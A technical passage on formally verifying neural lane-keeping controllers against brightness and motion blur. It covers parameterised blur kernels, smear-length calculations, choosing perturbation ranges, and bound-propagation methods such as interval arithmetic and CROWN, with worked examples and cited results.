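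Tone mapping also introduces an error in digital blur, because the kernel mixes pixel values after tone mapping, whereas real blur mixes the light before it. Mixing the pixel values of the example road and line equally gives 0.50. Mixing their light equally and then applying the 1/2.2 curve gives about 0.55, so digital blur makes the smeared line slightly too dark.

### Kernels with an adjustable strength

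A verifier needs a range of blurs, and the simplest way to define one is to blend the image with its blurred copy:

x(s) = (1 − s)x + s(k∗x) = x + s(k∗x − x), with 0 ≤ s ≤ 1.

The original image and the blurred copy are fixed, so every pixel is a straight-line function of the only unknown, s. The formula needs no clipping because an average of two valid pixel values is also valid.

Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, apply the same idea to the kernel, writing it as P = Az + B, where z is the strength and A and B are fixed grids of numbers. At z = 0 it is the identity kernel, which has a 1 in the centre and leaves the image unchanged, and at z = 1 it is the full blur. For a 3 × 3 camera-shake kernel at 45 degrees, the full blur has weights of 1/3 along one diagonal. At strength z, the centre weight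 is 1 − 2z/3, the other two weights on the diagonal are z/3, and the remaining six are zero. At half strength, the diagonal weights are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The box blur averages in all directions, so all nine weights are 1/9 at full strength. At strength z, its centre weight is 1 − 8z/9 and the others are z/9.

Convolution is linear, so the software can convolve the image x with A and B once each and store the results. A layer in front of the network then computes (A∗x)z + (B∗x), where z is the only unknown for the verifier. The method extends to several unknowns, but each kernel shape and angle in the study needs its own verification run. The kernels all have odd sizes, from 3 to 9, because an even-sized kernel has no centre pixel.

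Lowering a blur kernel's strength mixes the sharp image back in but does not shorten the smear. A horizontal five-pixel kernel at half strength has weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, which produce a sharp image with a faint smear over it. A three-pixel smear has three equal weights, which the five-pixel kernel cannot reproduce at any strength. A proof for every strength of the longer kernel therefore does not cover the shorter smear.

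This gap is easy to close for horizontal and vertical smears if each weight is the share of the exposure that the path spends over that pixel. Blending a three-pixel smear with a five-pixel smear then gives every length in between exactly. For example, a four-pixel smear has weights of 1/8, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, which is 3/8 of the shorter smear plus 5/8 of the longer one. A verifier can cover a wider range of lengths by taking such pairs one after another.

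Blur and brightness can also vary together. Applying a gain a and a shift b to the blended image gives

ax + w(k∗x − x) + b, where w = as.

This expression is linear in a, w and b, so three unknowns describe the combination, and clipping follows as before.

Some blur models are too nonlinear for verification tools to handle directly. In *veriFIRE* (2026), a study of an industrial wildfire detector, the researchers therefore trained a small network to imitate the sensor manufacturer's blur formula and placed it in front of the detector. They judged the imitation error negligible compared with the sensor's noise. Strictly speaking, however, the proof applies to the manufacturer's formula only if the verifier also accounts for this error.

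### How long the smear is

The length of a real smear depends on the camera, the speed and the exposure. Take a picture 640 pixels wide with a 90-degree view, the format that Ghalan and colleagues use. Its focal length in pixels is

f = 320 / tan 45° = 320.

Suppose that the camera sits 1.4 m above a flat road and points at the horizon. A road point at distance Z straight ahead appears fh/Z pixels below the horizon, where h is the camera's height. At 10 m this is 44.8 pixels. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a 10-millisecond exposure lasts while the car travels 0.3 m, and the point slides down the picture by about

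fh · vT / Z² = 320 × 1.4 × 0.3 / 100 ≈ 1.3 pixels.

Here v is the car's speed. For a point 5 m ahead, the smear is about 5.4 pixels. Halving the distance quadruples the smear, because the point is twice as far from the horizon in the picture and the same 0.3 m of travel is twice as large a share of the remaining distance. For an object moving sideways past the camera, *Enhanced Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Vehicles Using Imperfect Communication* (2024) gives a smear proportional to speed, exposure and focal length and inversely proportional to distance, so halving the distance only doubles it.

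The car also pitches on bumps. A pitch rate of 10 degrees per second turns the camera by 0.1 degrees during the exposure, which adds

320 × 0.00175 ≈ 0.6 pixels

at any distance. The same rate of turning left or right would add 0.6 pixels horizontally.

Shrinking the picture divides these lengths. If the software reduces the whole image to 80 pixels wide, the input width in Parameshwaran and Wang's study, every length falls by a factor of eight:

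| Cause of smear | Original image, 640 pixels wide | Shrunken image, 80 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| Forward motion, road point 10 m ahead | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| Forward motion, road point 5 m ahead | 5.4 | 0.67 |
| Pitch of 10° per second | 0.6 | 0.07 |

All of these smears are shorter than one pixel of the small image. Even an exposure lasting the full 33 milliseconds between frames would smear the point 10 m ahead by only 4.5 pixels, or 0.6 after shrinking. A five-pixel kernel applied to the small image corresponds to a 40-pixel smear in the original, far more than this car's forward motion causes at either distance. Shrinking the image can do more damage than the blur. A lane line 15 cm wide and 10 m ahead is 4.8 pixels wide in the original but only 0.6 in the small image, so its brightness mixes with the road's even without blur.

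The example also shows a weakness of using one kernel for the whole image. A single kernel suits camera rotation, which smears most of the picture by a similar amount, but not forward motion, which leaves the horizon almost sharp and smears the nearby road most. The blending formula still works for forward motion if the engineer replaces k∗x with a copy of x whose blur varies correctly across the picture, since that copy is also a fixed image.

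A mathematical description can also cover the camera's movement itself. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives a formula for the pixel values in terms of the camera's position and angle, and treats the movement as the unknown. The resulting set contains sharp images from slightly different viewpoints, while motion blur averages such views over one exposure. In lane keeping, a different viewpoint may also require different steering.

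### Smearing along the lane line and across it

A solid line should remain visible when motion blur runs along it, because the blur averages white paint with white paint. Blur across the line mixes paint with road. Once the smear is longer than the line is wide, the line's contrast is inversely proportional to the smear's length, so a 9.6-pixel smear across a 4.8-pixel line halves the contrast.

Blur from forward motion is fairly harmless on a straight road. In the image, each point on the road moves directly away from the spot on the horizon where the lane lines meet. A point on a lane line therefore slides along that line, so the edges of a solid line stay sharp. On dashed lines, the blur softens the ends of the dashes and shortens the clear gaps between them.

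Camera rotation is more likely to smear the image across the lane line. In the example above, a lane line 1.75 m to the side runs at about 39 degrees to the horizontal in the image, so vertical smear from pitching and horizontal smear from turning both have a component across it.

Direct evidence on lane lines is missing. Sayed and Brostow write that blur with one main direction removes more fine detail in that direction, which supports the mechanism. *Detecting Line Segments in Motion-blurred Images with Events* (2022) reports that a standard line detector became less accurate as blur increased, up to smears of 60 pixels, but it doesn't separate blur along the lines from blur across them.

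Brückner and Lomuscio varied the blur angle, and their networks for handwritten digits withstood blur at 90 degrees much better than at 45 or 135 degrees. The difference was smaller for networks that classify photographs. Part of the difference may come from length, because a diagonal kernel of the same grid size smears the image over a distance about 41% longer. But length doesn't explain why the digit networks also did better at 90 degrees than at 0 degrees, since the lengths match at those angles. Direction can therefore matter, but the size of its effect on lane keeping remains unmeasured, so a certificate for blur should state the angles it covers.

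### Independent pixel changes

Like the taxiway search, many verification studies let each pixel change by up to a fixed amount ε rather than modelling a physical cause. The set of images this allows is called a ball around the original image.

A ball large enough to include an ordinary brightness change also includes images from which no controller could steer correctly. Adding 0.2 to every pixel keeps the difference between the example road and line at 0.40, and a ball that contains the resulting image needs an ε of at least 0.2. That ball also contains the image in which the road rises from 0.30 to 0.50 and the line falls from 0.70 to 0.50, which makes the line invisible. No method could prove correct steering over that ball, so a verifier's failure to do so is due to the choice of set.

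A ball around a greyscale image of 80 by 64 pixels also has 5,120 unknowns, one for each pixel, while a brightness range has only one. When Mohapatra and colleagues converted colour changes into separate ranges for each pixel, they could certify only a small fraction of the range they certified with their extra-layer method.

Allowing every possible blur kernel causes a similar problem. Brückner and Lomuscio compare their method with an earlier one by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, which lets each pixel take any value between the darkest and brightest in its neighbourhood. A successful proof would cover every kernel of that size with weights between 0 and 1. However, the earlier method also allows images that no single kernel can produce, and it yielded no proofs in the comparison.

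### Blending two renders from the same position

Ghalan and colleagues take the disturbed image from the simulator instead of a formula. They blend clear frames with night-time and low-sun frames in the same way as with the foggy ones described earlier:

x(s) = x_clear + s(x_cond − x_clear), with 0 ≤ s ≤ 1.

This blend of two renders has the same form as the blur blend, and again there is one unknown in the verification problem. The second render can include changes that depend on position, such as headlights on the road ahead. Cropping and shrinking are linear, so blending two small network inputs gives exactly the same result as blending the full-size renders and then cropping and shrinking the blended image.

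The method needs pairs of images that differ only in the condition being modelled. The researchers considered a dataset of real roads photographed in good and bad conditions, but the two photographs in each pair came from separate drives, so the viewpoint and scene also differed. They also dropped rain, because the simulator's rain includes an element that changes randomly over time, which two fixed images can't represent.

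The intermediate images are blends, which may not match what the simulator would render. The light that gets through fog falls exponentially with the fog's density and with distance. Suppose that full fog lets through 4% of the light from an object 100 m away. Fog of half the density would let through 20%, but a half-strength blend keeps 52% of the clear image. At 10 m, the figures are 85% and 86%. The blend therefore leaves the distant road too visible, while the nearby road looks about right. This difference could affect the excessive steering that the researchers calculated at a fog strength of 0.41, which they had not yet checked by driving the car at intermediate strengths.

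They had first tried a physical formula for fog, the Koschmieder model, which dims each point according to its distance and adds the pale light that the fog scatters towards the camera. In the road area, the model accounted for about 85% of the variation in the pixel values of the simulator's fog (R² = 0.848). They still rejected it because the steering network reacted far more strongly to the model's fog than to the simulator's, and formulas for night failed in the same way.

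A good average match over pixels doesn't guarantee a good match where the network is sensitive. For example, the remaining 15% might include small errors along the lane markings that have a large effect on steering. The stronger reaction also doesn't make the model a safe overestimate, because another network might react less to the model than to the rendered fog. Engineers who use the brightness and blur formulas can make the same check by photographing a scene at two exposures from a fixed camera, applying the formula to one picture, and comparing the network's steering on the result with its steering on the other picture.

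## Choosing the range of brightness and blur to cover

The proof should cover the changes in brightness and blur that the car will meet on the road. The formulas for these changes don't determine how large they will be. A steering bound for brightness between 95% and 105% of the original may be correct, but that range is too narrow because the car will also drive under bridges and at dusk, when the picture's brightness changes far more.

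A range can also be too wide. In the earlier example, where the road has a value of 0.30 and the lane line 0.70, adding 0.7 to every pixel turns both white after clipping, and subtracting 0.7 turns both black. A left-hand bend and a right-hand bend could then produce the same image, and no controller can steer correctly for both. A failed proof would therefore give no useful information about the controller, as with the balls of independent pixel changes. A wide range also loosens the computed limits unless the verifier divides the range into more pieces.

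### Round numbers

Parameshwaran and Wang used brightness ranges of 80–120%, 60–140% and 50–150%, and vertical blur kernels of 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 pixels. They give no reason for these values. Round numbers are adequate for comparing two networks, one of the study's aims, but don't correspond to any particular tunnel, season or time of day.

A brightness range that is symmetric in pixel values can be uneven in the change in light it covers. Under the approximate tone curve described earlier, 50% to 150% of the original pixel values corresponds to about 22% to 244% of the original light, so the range covers a fall in light by a factor of 4.6 but a rise by a factor of only 2.4.

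Each brightness range contains the one before it, but the blur ranges don't overlap. A result for kernels of 5 and 6 pixels therefore doesn't cover kernels of 2, 3 or 4 pixels.

### Could a real exposure produce a six-pixel blur?

Converting a blur kernel's length to sensor pixels can show whether the camera could produce similar blur. Suppose the camera delivers 480 rows of pixels and the software shrinks the whole picture to 64 rows, the height of Parameshwaran and Wang's input images. Each row of the small image then represents 7.5 original rows, so a six-pixel vertical kernel applied to the small image corresponds to a smear of 45 sensor pixels.

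The example camera from the previous section has a focal length of 320 pixels, so it would have to tilt by about 8 degrees while the shutter is open to produce a smear of that length. In a 10-millisecond exposure, that means tilting at about 800 degrees per second, or more than two turns every second. Forward motion at 108 km/h would produce such a smear only on road less than about 2 m ahead, at the very bottom of the picture.

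The answer depends on cropping and on whether the blur comes before or after shrinking:

| Processing order | Smear on the sensor (pixels) | Tilt during the exposure | Pitch rate, 10 ms exposure | Pitch rate, 33 ms exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink 480 rows to 64, then blur | 45 | 8.0° | 800°/s | 240°/s |
| Crop to 240 rows, shrink to 64, then blur | 22.5 | 4.0° | 400°/s | 120°/s |
| Blur, then shrink | 6 | 1.1° | 107°/s | 32°/s |

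Parameshwaran and Wang don't state how many rows the original images had, so the 480 is an assumption. They resized and cropped the images, and their illustration of the processing steps suggests they added the blur afterwards. If so, even the two-pixel kernel corresponds to 7.5 to 15 sensor pixels, depending on the crop, and a one-pixel kernel leaves the image unchanged. Most of the blur the example camera would produce would then fall between no blur and the mildest kernel they tried. A kernel with an adjustable strength, starting from zero, would cover some of this gap.

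### The strongest change a person can see through

Another approach is to set the limit at the point where a person can no longer understand the image. Lambertenghi and colleagues increased each perturbation until they reached that point, took the level just before it as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. This excludes images from which nobody could steer, and it takes little time.

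The researchers set the limits by their own judgement, without a panel of participants, and the limits may be uneven. At the strongest level, Gaussian blur damaged the segmentation results far more than brightness did. The network may tolerate brightness changes unusually well, or the researchers may have set the brightness limit much further than the blur limit from the point where images become illegible.

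Experiments can also measure human limits. For *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) recruited about 2,000 participants online. Participants saw each image for 0.2 seconds and decided whether it contained a car. The study tested eight kinds of change, with 1,000 pairs of original and changed images for each kind and five people judging each image. The researchers looked for the amount of change at which people's accuracy fell significantly.

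They measured that amount as visual change, a score from 0 (no visible loss of quality) to 1 (all visual information lost). A fixed brightness shift would have been a poor measure because its effect depends on the picture. Adding 0.3 to the example road and line gives 0.60 and 1.00, which preserves their difference of 0.40. In a brighter picture where they are 0.60 and 0.95, the same shift gives 0.90 and 1.00, which reduces the difference from 0.35 to 0.10. For a change with one adjustable strength, an engineer can raise the strength on each frame until the visual change reaches the limit, which gives each frame its own range.

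Hu and colleagues' limits don't apply directly to lane keeping. People could still recognise cars at a visual change of 0.98 under defocus blur, but deciding whether a picture contains a car is much easier than locating a lane line. If the example camera's picture is shrunk to 80 pixels wide, one pixel covers 25 cm of road width at a distance of 10 m, so a person could recognise the road and still misjudge the line's position by enough to matter.

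The limits also depend on the kind of image. The contrast limit was 0.77 on ordinary photographs and 0.63 on a set of very small ones. The paper gives inconsistent brightness limits for ordinary photographs, 0.87 in its table of limits and 0.80 in the text.

For lane keeping, researchers could have people mark the centre of the lane on disturbed frames and find the strength of the disturbance at which their errors start to grow. Participants should see the same small image as the network, because the full-size picture contains more information. The result would show what the controller can reasonably be required to handle, which may differ from what its camera will record.

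### Severity levels from a benchmark

Engineers can also take brightness and blur levels from ImageNet-C, a public benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It applies 15 kinds of corruption, including brightness and motion blur, to a standard set of photographs at five severity levels. Using these levels makes results easy to reproduce and compare.

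ImageNet-C's levels cover the range of possible changes unevenly. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) divided the visual-change scale into 40 equal intervals and counted those containing at least 20 benchmark images. ImageNet-C covered 59% of the intervals for brightness and 33% for motion blur. Such gaps can affect which network looks better. Under Gaussian noise, a network called SIN scored higher than a related one on ImageNet-C but lower across the whole scale.

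A proof can cover every strength from zero to the top level, so for a certificate the choice of top level matters more than the gaps between levels. Hu and colleagues found that ImageNet-C goes beyond what people tolerate for brightness but stops short of it for defocus blur. *SwordBench* (2026), a later evaluation of image-recognition methods, leaves out ImageNet-C's level 5 because the corruption often hides the object. The levels were also designed for photographs of objects, and a blur of a given number of pixels has a different effect on a small road image.

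Shen and colleagues tested 14 kinds of corruption on 7,718 people and found that accuracy fell slowly at first, then much faster beyond a turning point. An upper limit just below that point may be better because it would at least have a measured basis, although their participants were also recognising objects rather than judging a car's position.

### Rendered conditions

When the range ends at a rendered scene, as in the fog, night and low-sun blends of Ghalan and colleagues, the simulator's settings determine its upper limit. The range does not cover denser fog or a darker night than the simulator rendered.

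The name of a condition can also mislead. In the "low sun" condition on the arterial road, the surrounding terrain shaded the whole road, and there was no artificial light. This changed the images there more than fog or night did. Despite the name, a certificate for this condition doesn't cover glare from driving into the sun, which the researchers list as future work.

They also had to decide how the strength may vary along the road. Their proof lets it change freely between 133 positions on the arterial road, which is why they could not certify that the network trained on mixed conditions stays within tolerance in fog or at night. The worst combinations of strengths raised the average steering deviation to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night.

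At the car's speed, the positions are about 14 m apart. Fog is unlikely to switch repeatedly between absent and full over that distance, so the set is probably too wide for fog. Whether it is too wide for night is less clear, because street lamps can change the light over that distance. Limiting how much the strength can change between neighbouring positions would make the set more realistic.

### Measuring the camera, the car and the light

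The approach best suited to a claim about a particular car is to measure what its camera records where the car is meant to drive. None of the lane-keeping studies above does this. A workable procedure would be:

1. List the conditions in the operational design domain, including speeds, road surfaces, street lighting and sudden changes such as tunnel exits.
2. Drive in each condition and log every frame's exposure time and gain (the amplification of the sensor's signal), along with the car's speed and the camera's rate of rotation. The gyroscope should sit on the camera itself, since the mounting can vibrate differently from the car, and should take several readings during each exposure.
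3. Convert each frame's log into a blur length, using the formulas in the previous section. For brightness, compare the frame with a reference picture of the same place and find the gain and shift that best match them. A large remaining difference shows that the brightness formula doesn't describe the condition well.
4. Take a stated percentile of the strengths in each condition, such as the 99.9th.
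5. Add a stated margin for differences between cars, worn suspension and conditions that the test drives missed.

Suppose the 99.9th percentile of blur on an unlit road is 2.2 pixels in the original picture. A 25% margin raises it to about 2.8 pixels, which is about 0.35 pixels after the picture is shrunk by a factor of eight. The engineer should calculate blur for each frame before taking the percentile. Multiplying a high percentile of exposure time by a high percentile of rotation rate gives the wrong answer, because the two extremes may rarely occur together.

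Each condition also needs its own percentile. If night driving makes up 5% of the log, a 99th percentile over the whole log could leave out a fifth of the night frames, because the 1% of frames it excludes could all come from night driving.

A range that covers 99.9% of frames can still exclude a dangerous event. At 30 frames per second, the excluded 0.1% amounts to 108 frames in an hour. Scattered frames may do little harm, but 108 in a row last 3.6 seconds, almost twice the 1.85 seconds for which Ghalan and colleagues assume a steering error persists. The log should therefore record how long brightness or blur stays outside the range each time. Neighbouring frames are also very similar, so an hour of driving provides far fewer than 108,000 independent samples.

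*Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) uses recorded head movements to calculate that fewer than 35% of frames would have less than one pixel of blur, given a 5-millisecond exposure and a resolution of 2 arcminutes per pixel. The example car camera has about 11 arcminutes per pixel at the centre of its image, so the same rotation would cause less than a fifth as much blur, measured in pixels. The same method can be used for cars, but the percentage would need to be recalculated.

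*A Dataset and Model for Realistic License Plate Deblurring* (2024) used two identical cameras, one with a very short exposure and one with a longer one. A similar pair in a test car would show whether applying the blur formula to the sharp picture reproduces the blurred one.

### Darkness and blur together

Brightness and blur need a joint range because a camera in dim light must trade blur against noise, as *DiffPhysCam* (2025), a paper on camera simulation, also describes. *Long Exposure Localization in Darkness Using Consumer Cameras* (2025) used a webcam exposure of 200 milliseconds on dark suburban streets and at most 67 milliseconds by day. At the same speed and vibration, the smear at night would be at least about three times as long.

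Automatic exposure makes the relationship less simple than "darker means more blurred", because the camera needs time to adjust:

| Situation | Exposure time | Picture brightness | Likely blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady daylight | Short | Normal | Low |
| Dusk | Longer | Normal | Higher |
| Unlit road at night | At its maximum | Dark, with more noise | Highest |
| Just after entering a tunnel | Still short | Dark | Low |
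| Just after leaving a tunnel | Still long | Too bright | Higher |

Testing every brightness in the range with every blur up to the maximum covers all these cases. If the proof fails, the engineer can use the log to remove combinations that don't occur, such as an extremely bright picture with the longest night-time blur, but removing every bright, blurred picture would also remove tunnel exits.

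The engineer can also reduce the blur range by limiting the camera's exposure time. *Planar Velocity Estimation for Fast-Moving Mobile Robots Using Event-Based Optical Flow* (2025) calculates the longest exposure that keeps blur below a chosen level at each speed, for a camera pointing at the ground. For the example car camera, a maximum exposure of about 18 milliseconds keeps the blur from a pitch rate of 10 degrees per second below one pixel. A shorter exposure makes the picture darker or noisier at night, so the brightness range may have to grow, and the proof may need to cover noise as well.

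The engineer should fix the range before running the verifier, to avoid the temptation to shrink it until the proof succeeds. If the proof fails on images similar to those in the log, and a person could steer from them, the controller needs improvement. If nobody could steer from them, the car needs better lighting, another sensor or a narrower operational design domain. Without one of these changes, removing the images from the range would only hide the problem, because the car would still encounter them.

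## Proving a steering bound for one image

Once the engineer has set the range, a verifier can compute the steering bound for one camera frame. Testing closely spaced images from the range would leave the images between them untested.

Bound propagation leaves no such gaps because it passes the whole set of images through the network at once. A network with two input pixels is small enough to show this by hand.

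### A two-pixel network

The network takes pixels x₁ and x₂ and computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

steering = h₁ − 0.5·h₂.

The unit h₁ responds to the difference between the pixels, and h₂ responds when the picture is bright overall. For the image (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 0.2 and h₂ is 0, so the steering is 0.2.

Suppose that a brightness shift b between −0.2 and 0.2 changes both pixels together. Their difference stays at 0.2, so h₁ doesn't change. The input to h₂ becomes 2b, which gives

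steering = 0.2 − 0.5·ReLU(2b).

The steering stays at 0.2 for every darker image and falls to 0 at the brightest one. Its true range is [0, 0.2].

Suppose instead that each pixel can change independently by up to 0.2. The steering value is highest for the image (0.8, 0.2), at 0.6, and lowest for (0.6, 0.6), at −0.1. The true range is therefore [−0.1, 0.6], which is 3.5 times as wide and includes steering in the opposite direction. A better verifier couldn't narrow it, because images in the set reach both ends. An engineer who used independent pixel changes to study brightness would conclude that the network might steer the wrong way, although no allowed brightness shift makes it do so.

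### Interval propagation

The simplest form of bound propagation stores a lowest and a highest value for each unit. For independent changes of up to 0.2, the calculation has four steps:

1. The pixels lie in [0.4, 0.8] and [0.2, 0.6].
2. Therefore x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.2, 0.6], and x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies in [−0.4, 0.4].
3. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so h₁ lies in [0, 0.6] and h₂ in [0, 0.4].
4. The lowest steering value is 0 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2, and the highest is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6.

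The result, [−0.2, 0.6], is sound because it contains the true range, but its lower limit is 0.1 too low. Steering of −0.2 would require both h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.4, but only the image (0.8, 0.6) makes h₂ equal to 0.4, and for that image h₁ is 0.2. Interval propagation doesn't account for the fact that both units depend on the same pixels. The network would satisfy a requirement that steering never fall below −0.15, but this method couldn't prove it.

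The same weakness can make the range too wide even when the set is well chosen. If the software first converts the brightness shift into a separate range for each pixel, it gets [−0.2, 0.6] again, as in step 1. It can avoid this by keeping b as the unknown and merging the brightness formula with the network's first layer. The difference then becomes (0.6 + b) − (0.4 + b) = 0.2, b cancels, and interval propagation returns the exact range, [0, 0.2]. In a deeper network, interval propagation loses the dependencies between values in later layers in the same way, so the intervals usually become much too wide.

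### The lines that CROWN draws around each ReLU

CROWN, a method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues published in 2018, preserves some of these connections by bounding each unit with straight-line functions of the network's input. A ReLU needs no approximation if its input z is always positive, when it returns z, or always negative, when it returns 0. If z ranges from a negative value l to a positive value u, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two lines:

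αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at l and u. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope α from 0 to 1.

In the example with independent pixel changes, the upper line for h₂ is 0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.2. A lower limit on steering combines the lower line for h₁ with the upper line for h₂, because the network subtracts h₂:

steering ≥ α(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5[0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.2].

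The right-hand side is linear in the pixels, so its minimum lies at a corner of their ranges. With α = 0.25, x₁ cancels and the expression becomes 0.15 − 0.5x₂, whose minimum is −0.15. This bound is tighter than the interval limit of −0.2, but below the true minimum of −0.1.

The limit depends on the choice of slope α. CROWN's usual rule sets α to 1 when z reaches further above zero than below it, as it does for h₁, and this gives a limit of −0.3, which is worse than the one from interval propagation. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten the limit. Since CROWN and interval propagation are both sound, software can also run both and keep the tighter result.

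CROWN takes more arithmetic as a network grows because it computes limits for every uncertain unit by substituting lines back through all the earlier layers. For ten fully connected layers of 1,000 units each, it takes about 90 billion multiplications, while interval propagation takes about 20 million, or about as many as running the network twice. When brightness is the only unknown, the software can instead carry the lines forward as functions of b, which takes a few times as much arithmetic as running the network once.

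### Splitting the perturbation range

Dividing the range into pieces also tightens the limits. The verifier bounds the steering on each piece and then takes the lowest and highest results. The table shows the effect on the brightness example when the software uses the wasteful version of interval propagation, with a separate range for each pixel:

| Pieces | Computed limits on steering |
|---|---|
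| 1 | [−0.2, 0.6] |
| 2 | [−0.2, 0.4] |
| 4 | [−0.1, 0.3] |
| 8 | [−0.05, 0.25] |
| 16 | [−0.025, 0.225] |
| True range | [0, 0.2] |

Once there are two pieces, each doubling of their number halves the excess at the upper end, and once there are four, it halves the excess at both ends. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of pieces, which is practical for one unknown. Splitting two unknowns into sixteen pieces each gives 256 combinations. Splitting every pixel's range in two in an image of 80 by 64 pixels would give 2⁵¹²⁰.

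For some perturbations, splitting the range is unavoidable. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when a method like CROWN certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies every blend of those images. This does not matter for an unclipped brightness shift, because blending a darker and a brighter copy gives another copy within the range. But blending copies of a picture rotated by many different angles can produce an image that belongs to a different class, and then a single pass cannot certify the whole range.

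A few pieces were enough for the colour changes in their study, but for rotation they needed about 40,000 pieces for good results on two of their datasets. They reduced the computation by calculating limits for small pieces separately, then merging those limits at each layer to draw one shared set of lines.

### Exact solvers and branching

An exact solver accounts for both the on and off states of each uncertain ReLU, so the two ReLUs in the example give four cases. Within each case, the steering is a linear function of the pixels, so a standard optimisation method finds its true minimum. The smallest of the four minimums is −0.1.

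| Method, independent pixel changes of ±0.2 | Limits on steering |
|---|---|
| Interval propagation | [−0.2, 0.6] |
| CROWN, usual slope rule | [−0.3, 0.6] |
| CROWN, adjusted slopes | [−0.15, 0.6] |
| Exact solver | [−0.1, 0.6] |

The number of cases can double with every uncertain ReLU. Solvers such as Marabou and Venus rule out many cases without examining them, but *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* describes exact methods as limited to small networks. Elboher and colleagues used Marabou on the Airbus runway network, which has about 8,000 ReLUs and takes images of 32 by 32 pixels, with time limits of 6.25 hours per query and 80 hours per image. The analysis timed out for 48 of 1,145 images when noise and brightness varied together, but all the contrast queries, which have one unknown, finished.

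The tool α,β-CROWN combines the two approaches. It first computes limits with adjusted slopes. If these don't prove the steering bound, it picks an uncertain ReLU, treats the on and off cases separately and computes the limits again. It repeats this until it proves the bound in every case, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. According to the same paper on homographies, tools of this family have dominated the field's recent annual contests.

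The best method depends mainly on the number of unknowns. Brückner and Lomuscio note that splitting the input range works particularly well when there are few unknowns, and that splitting ReLUs suits perturbations with many. Brightness and blur have few, so an engineer certifying them should try range splitting first. α,β-CROWN's ReLU splitting is more useful for noise, where every pixel varies separately. An exact solver is worth the extra computing time when the network is small and the engineer needs the true worst case, or needs to know whether an "unknown" result corresponds to a real failure.

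### Results for brightness, contrast and noise

Mohapatra and colleagues added a layer in front of the network that turns brightness and contrast into unknowns existing verifiers can handle, and later work on such perturbations builds on this layer. They cite earlier work from 2018 on linear brightness and contrast changes, and a 2019 method that uses sampling and linear programming to cover brightness, contrast and geometric changes. Brückner and Lomuscio also credit a 2018 paper by Kouvaros and Lomuscio with placing layers in front of a network.

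The numbers show how much the choice of unknowns matters. For a small network that classifies German traffic signs, Mohapatra and colleagues looked for the largest lightness change, on a scale where 1 separates black from white, that could not turn the correct label into a randomly chosen wrong one:

| Method | Average certified lightness change |
|---|---|
| Same range for every pixel | 0.0025 |
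| Range fitted to each pixel | 0.005 |
| One unknown, in an extra layer | 0.134 |
| One unknown, with the range split | 0.332 |

A grid search found label changes at an average of 0.365, so a better verifier could have improved the result only slightly. The first two results cover changes far smaller than ordinary changes in light. When varying brightness and contrast together, the researchers changed contrast by at most 5%, a much narrower range than the 80–120% brightness ranges in lane-keeping studies.

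In the runway study, Elboher and colleagues compared brightness shifts with noise (independent pixel changes) on the Airbus network, which labels an image as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these. The network labelled 85.3% of the test images correctly, and they verified the network only on those images, for brightness shifts of up to 0.5 and noise of up to 0.2. It was considerably more robust to brightness shifts than to noise.

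The direction of that result was certain in advance, because changing each pixel independently by up to 0.1 includes the case where every pixel shifts by the same 0.1. No network can therefore be more robust to noise than to brightness changes of the same size. Only the size of the gap, which depends on the network, is informative. The result also doesn't mean that a camera's actual noise is more dangerous than its brightness changes, because a verifier searches for the worst possible pattern of pixel changes, which random noise is very unlikely to produce.

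If the network passes a wide range, it also passes every narrower range within it, and if it fails a narrow range, it fails every wider range that contains it. The researchers used this to deduce the answers to 59% of the noise and brightness queries and 62% of the contrast queries without running the verifier. The same reasoning works for steering, so an engineer can search each frame for the widest brightness range that keeps the steering output within its limits.

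### Results for motion blur

Brückner and Lomuscio's layer in front of the network turns a blur strength into a blurred image, and the verifier then splits the range of strengths. They tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits or small colour photographs. The digit networks have two, four and six layers of 256 ReLUs. The photograph networks include three small convolutional networks, a residual network (whose shortcuts carry values past some layers) trained against adversarial attacks, and a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters.

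They verified motion blur at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees separately, and the table combines the results. Each percentage is the share of queries in which the network provably kept the correct label at every strength from zero to the value shown.

| Kernel size | ResNet18, strength up to 0.2 | ResNet18, up to 0.6 | ResNet18, up to 1 | Digit networks, up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92.5% | 87.0% | 79.5% | 96.7% |
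| 5 | 92.0% | 79.0% | 56.5% | 87.8% |
| 7 | 90.5% | 74.0% | 42.5% | 68.9% |
| 9 | 91.0% | 72.0% | 37.0% | 50.6% |

All the other queries in the table ended with a counterexample, so the low percentages for strong blur reflect failures of the networks, not loose bounds. Some of these blurs are severe: a nine-pixel kernel spans more than a quarter of a 32-pixel-wide photograph.

Computing time stayed manageable because each query had only one unknown. Across all the kinds of blur and sharpening in the study, queries averaged about two seconds for the digit networks and between 75 and 300 seconds for ResNet18. Verifying one frame might therefore be feasible for a lane-keeping network similar in size to ResNet18, but 1,000 frames at 300 seconds each would take about three and a half days for a single kernel and angle on the same server.

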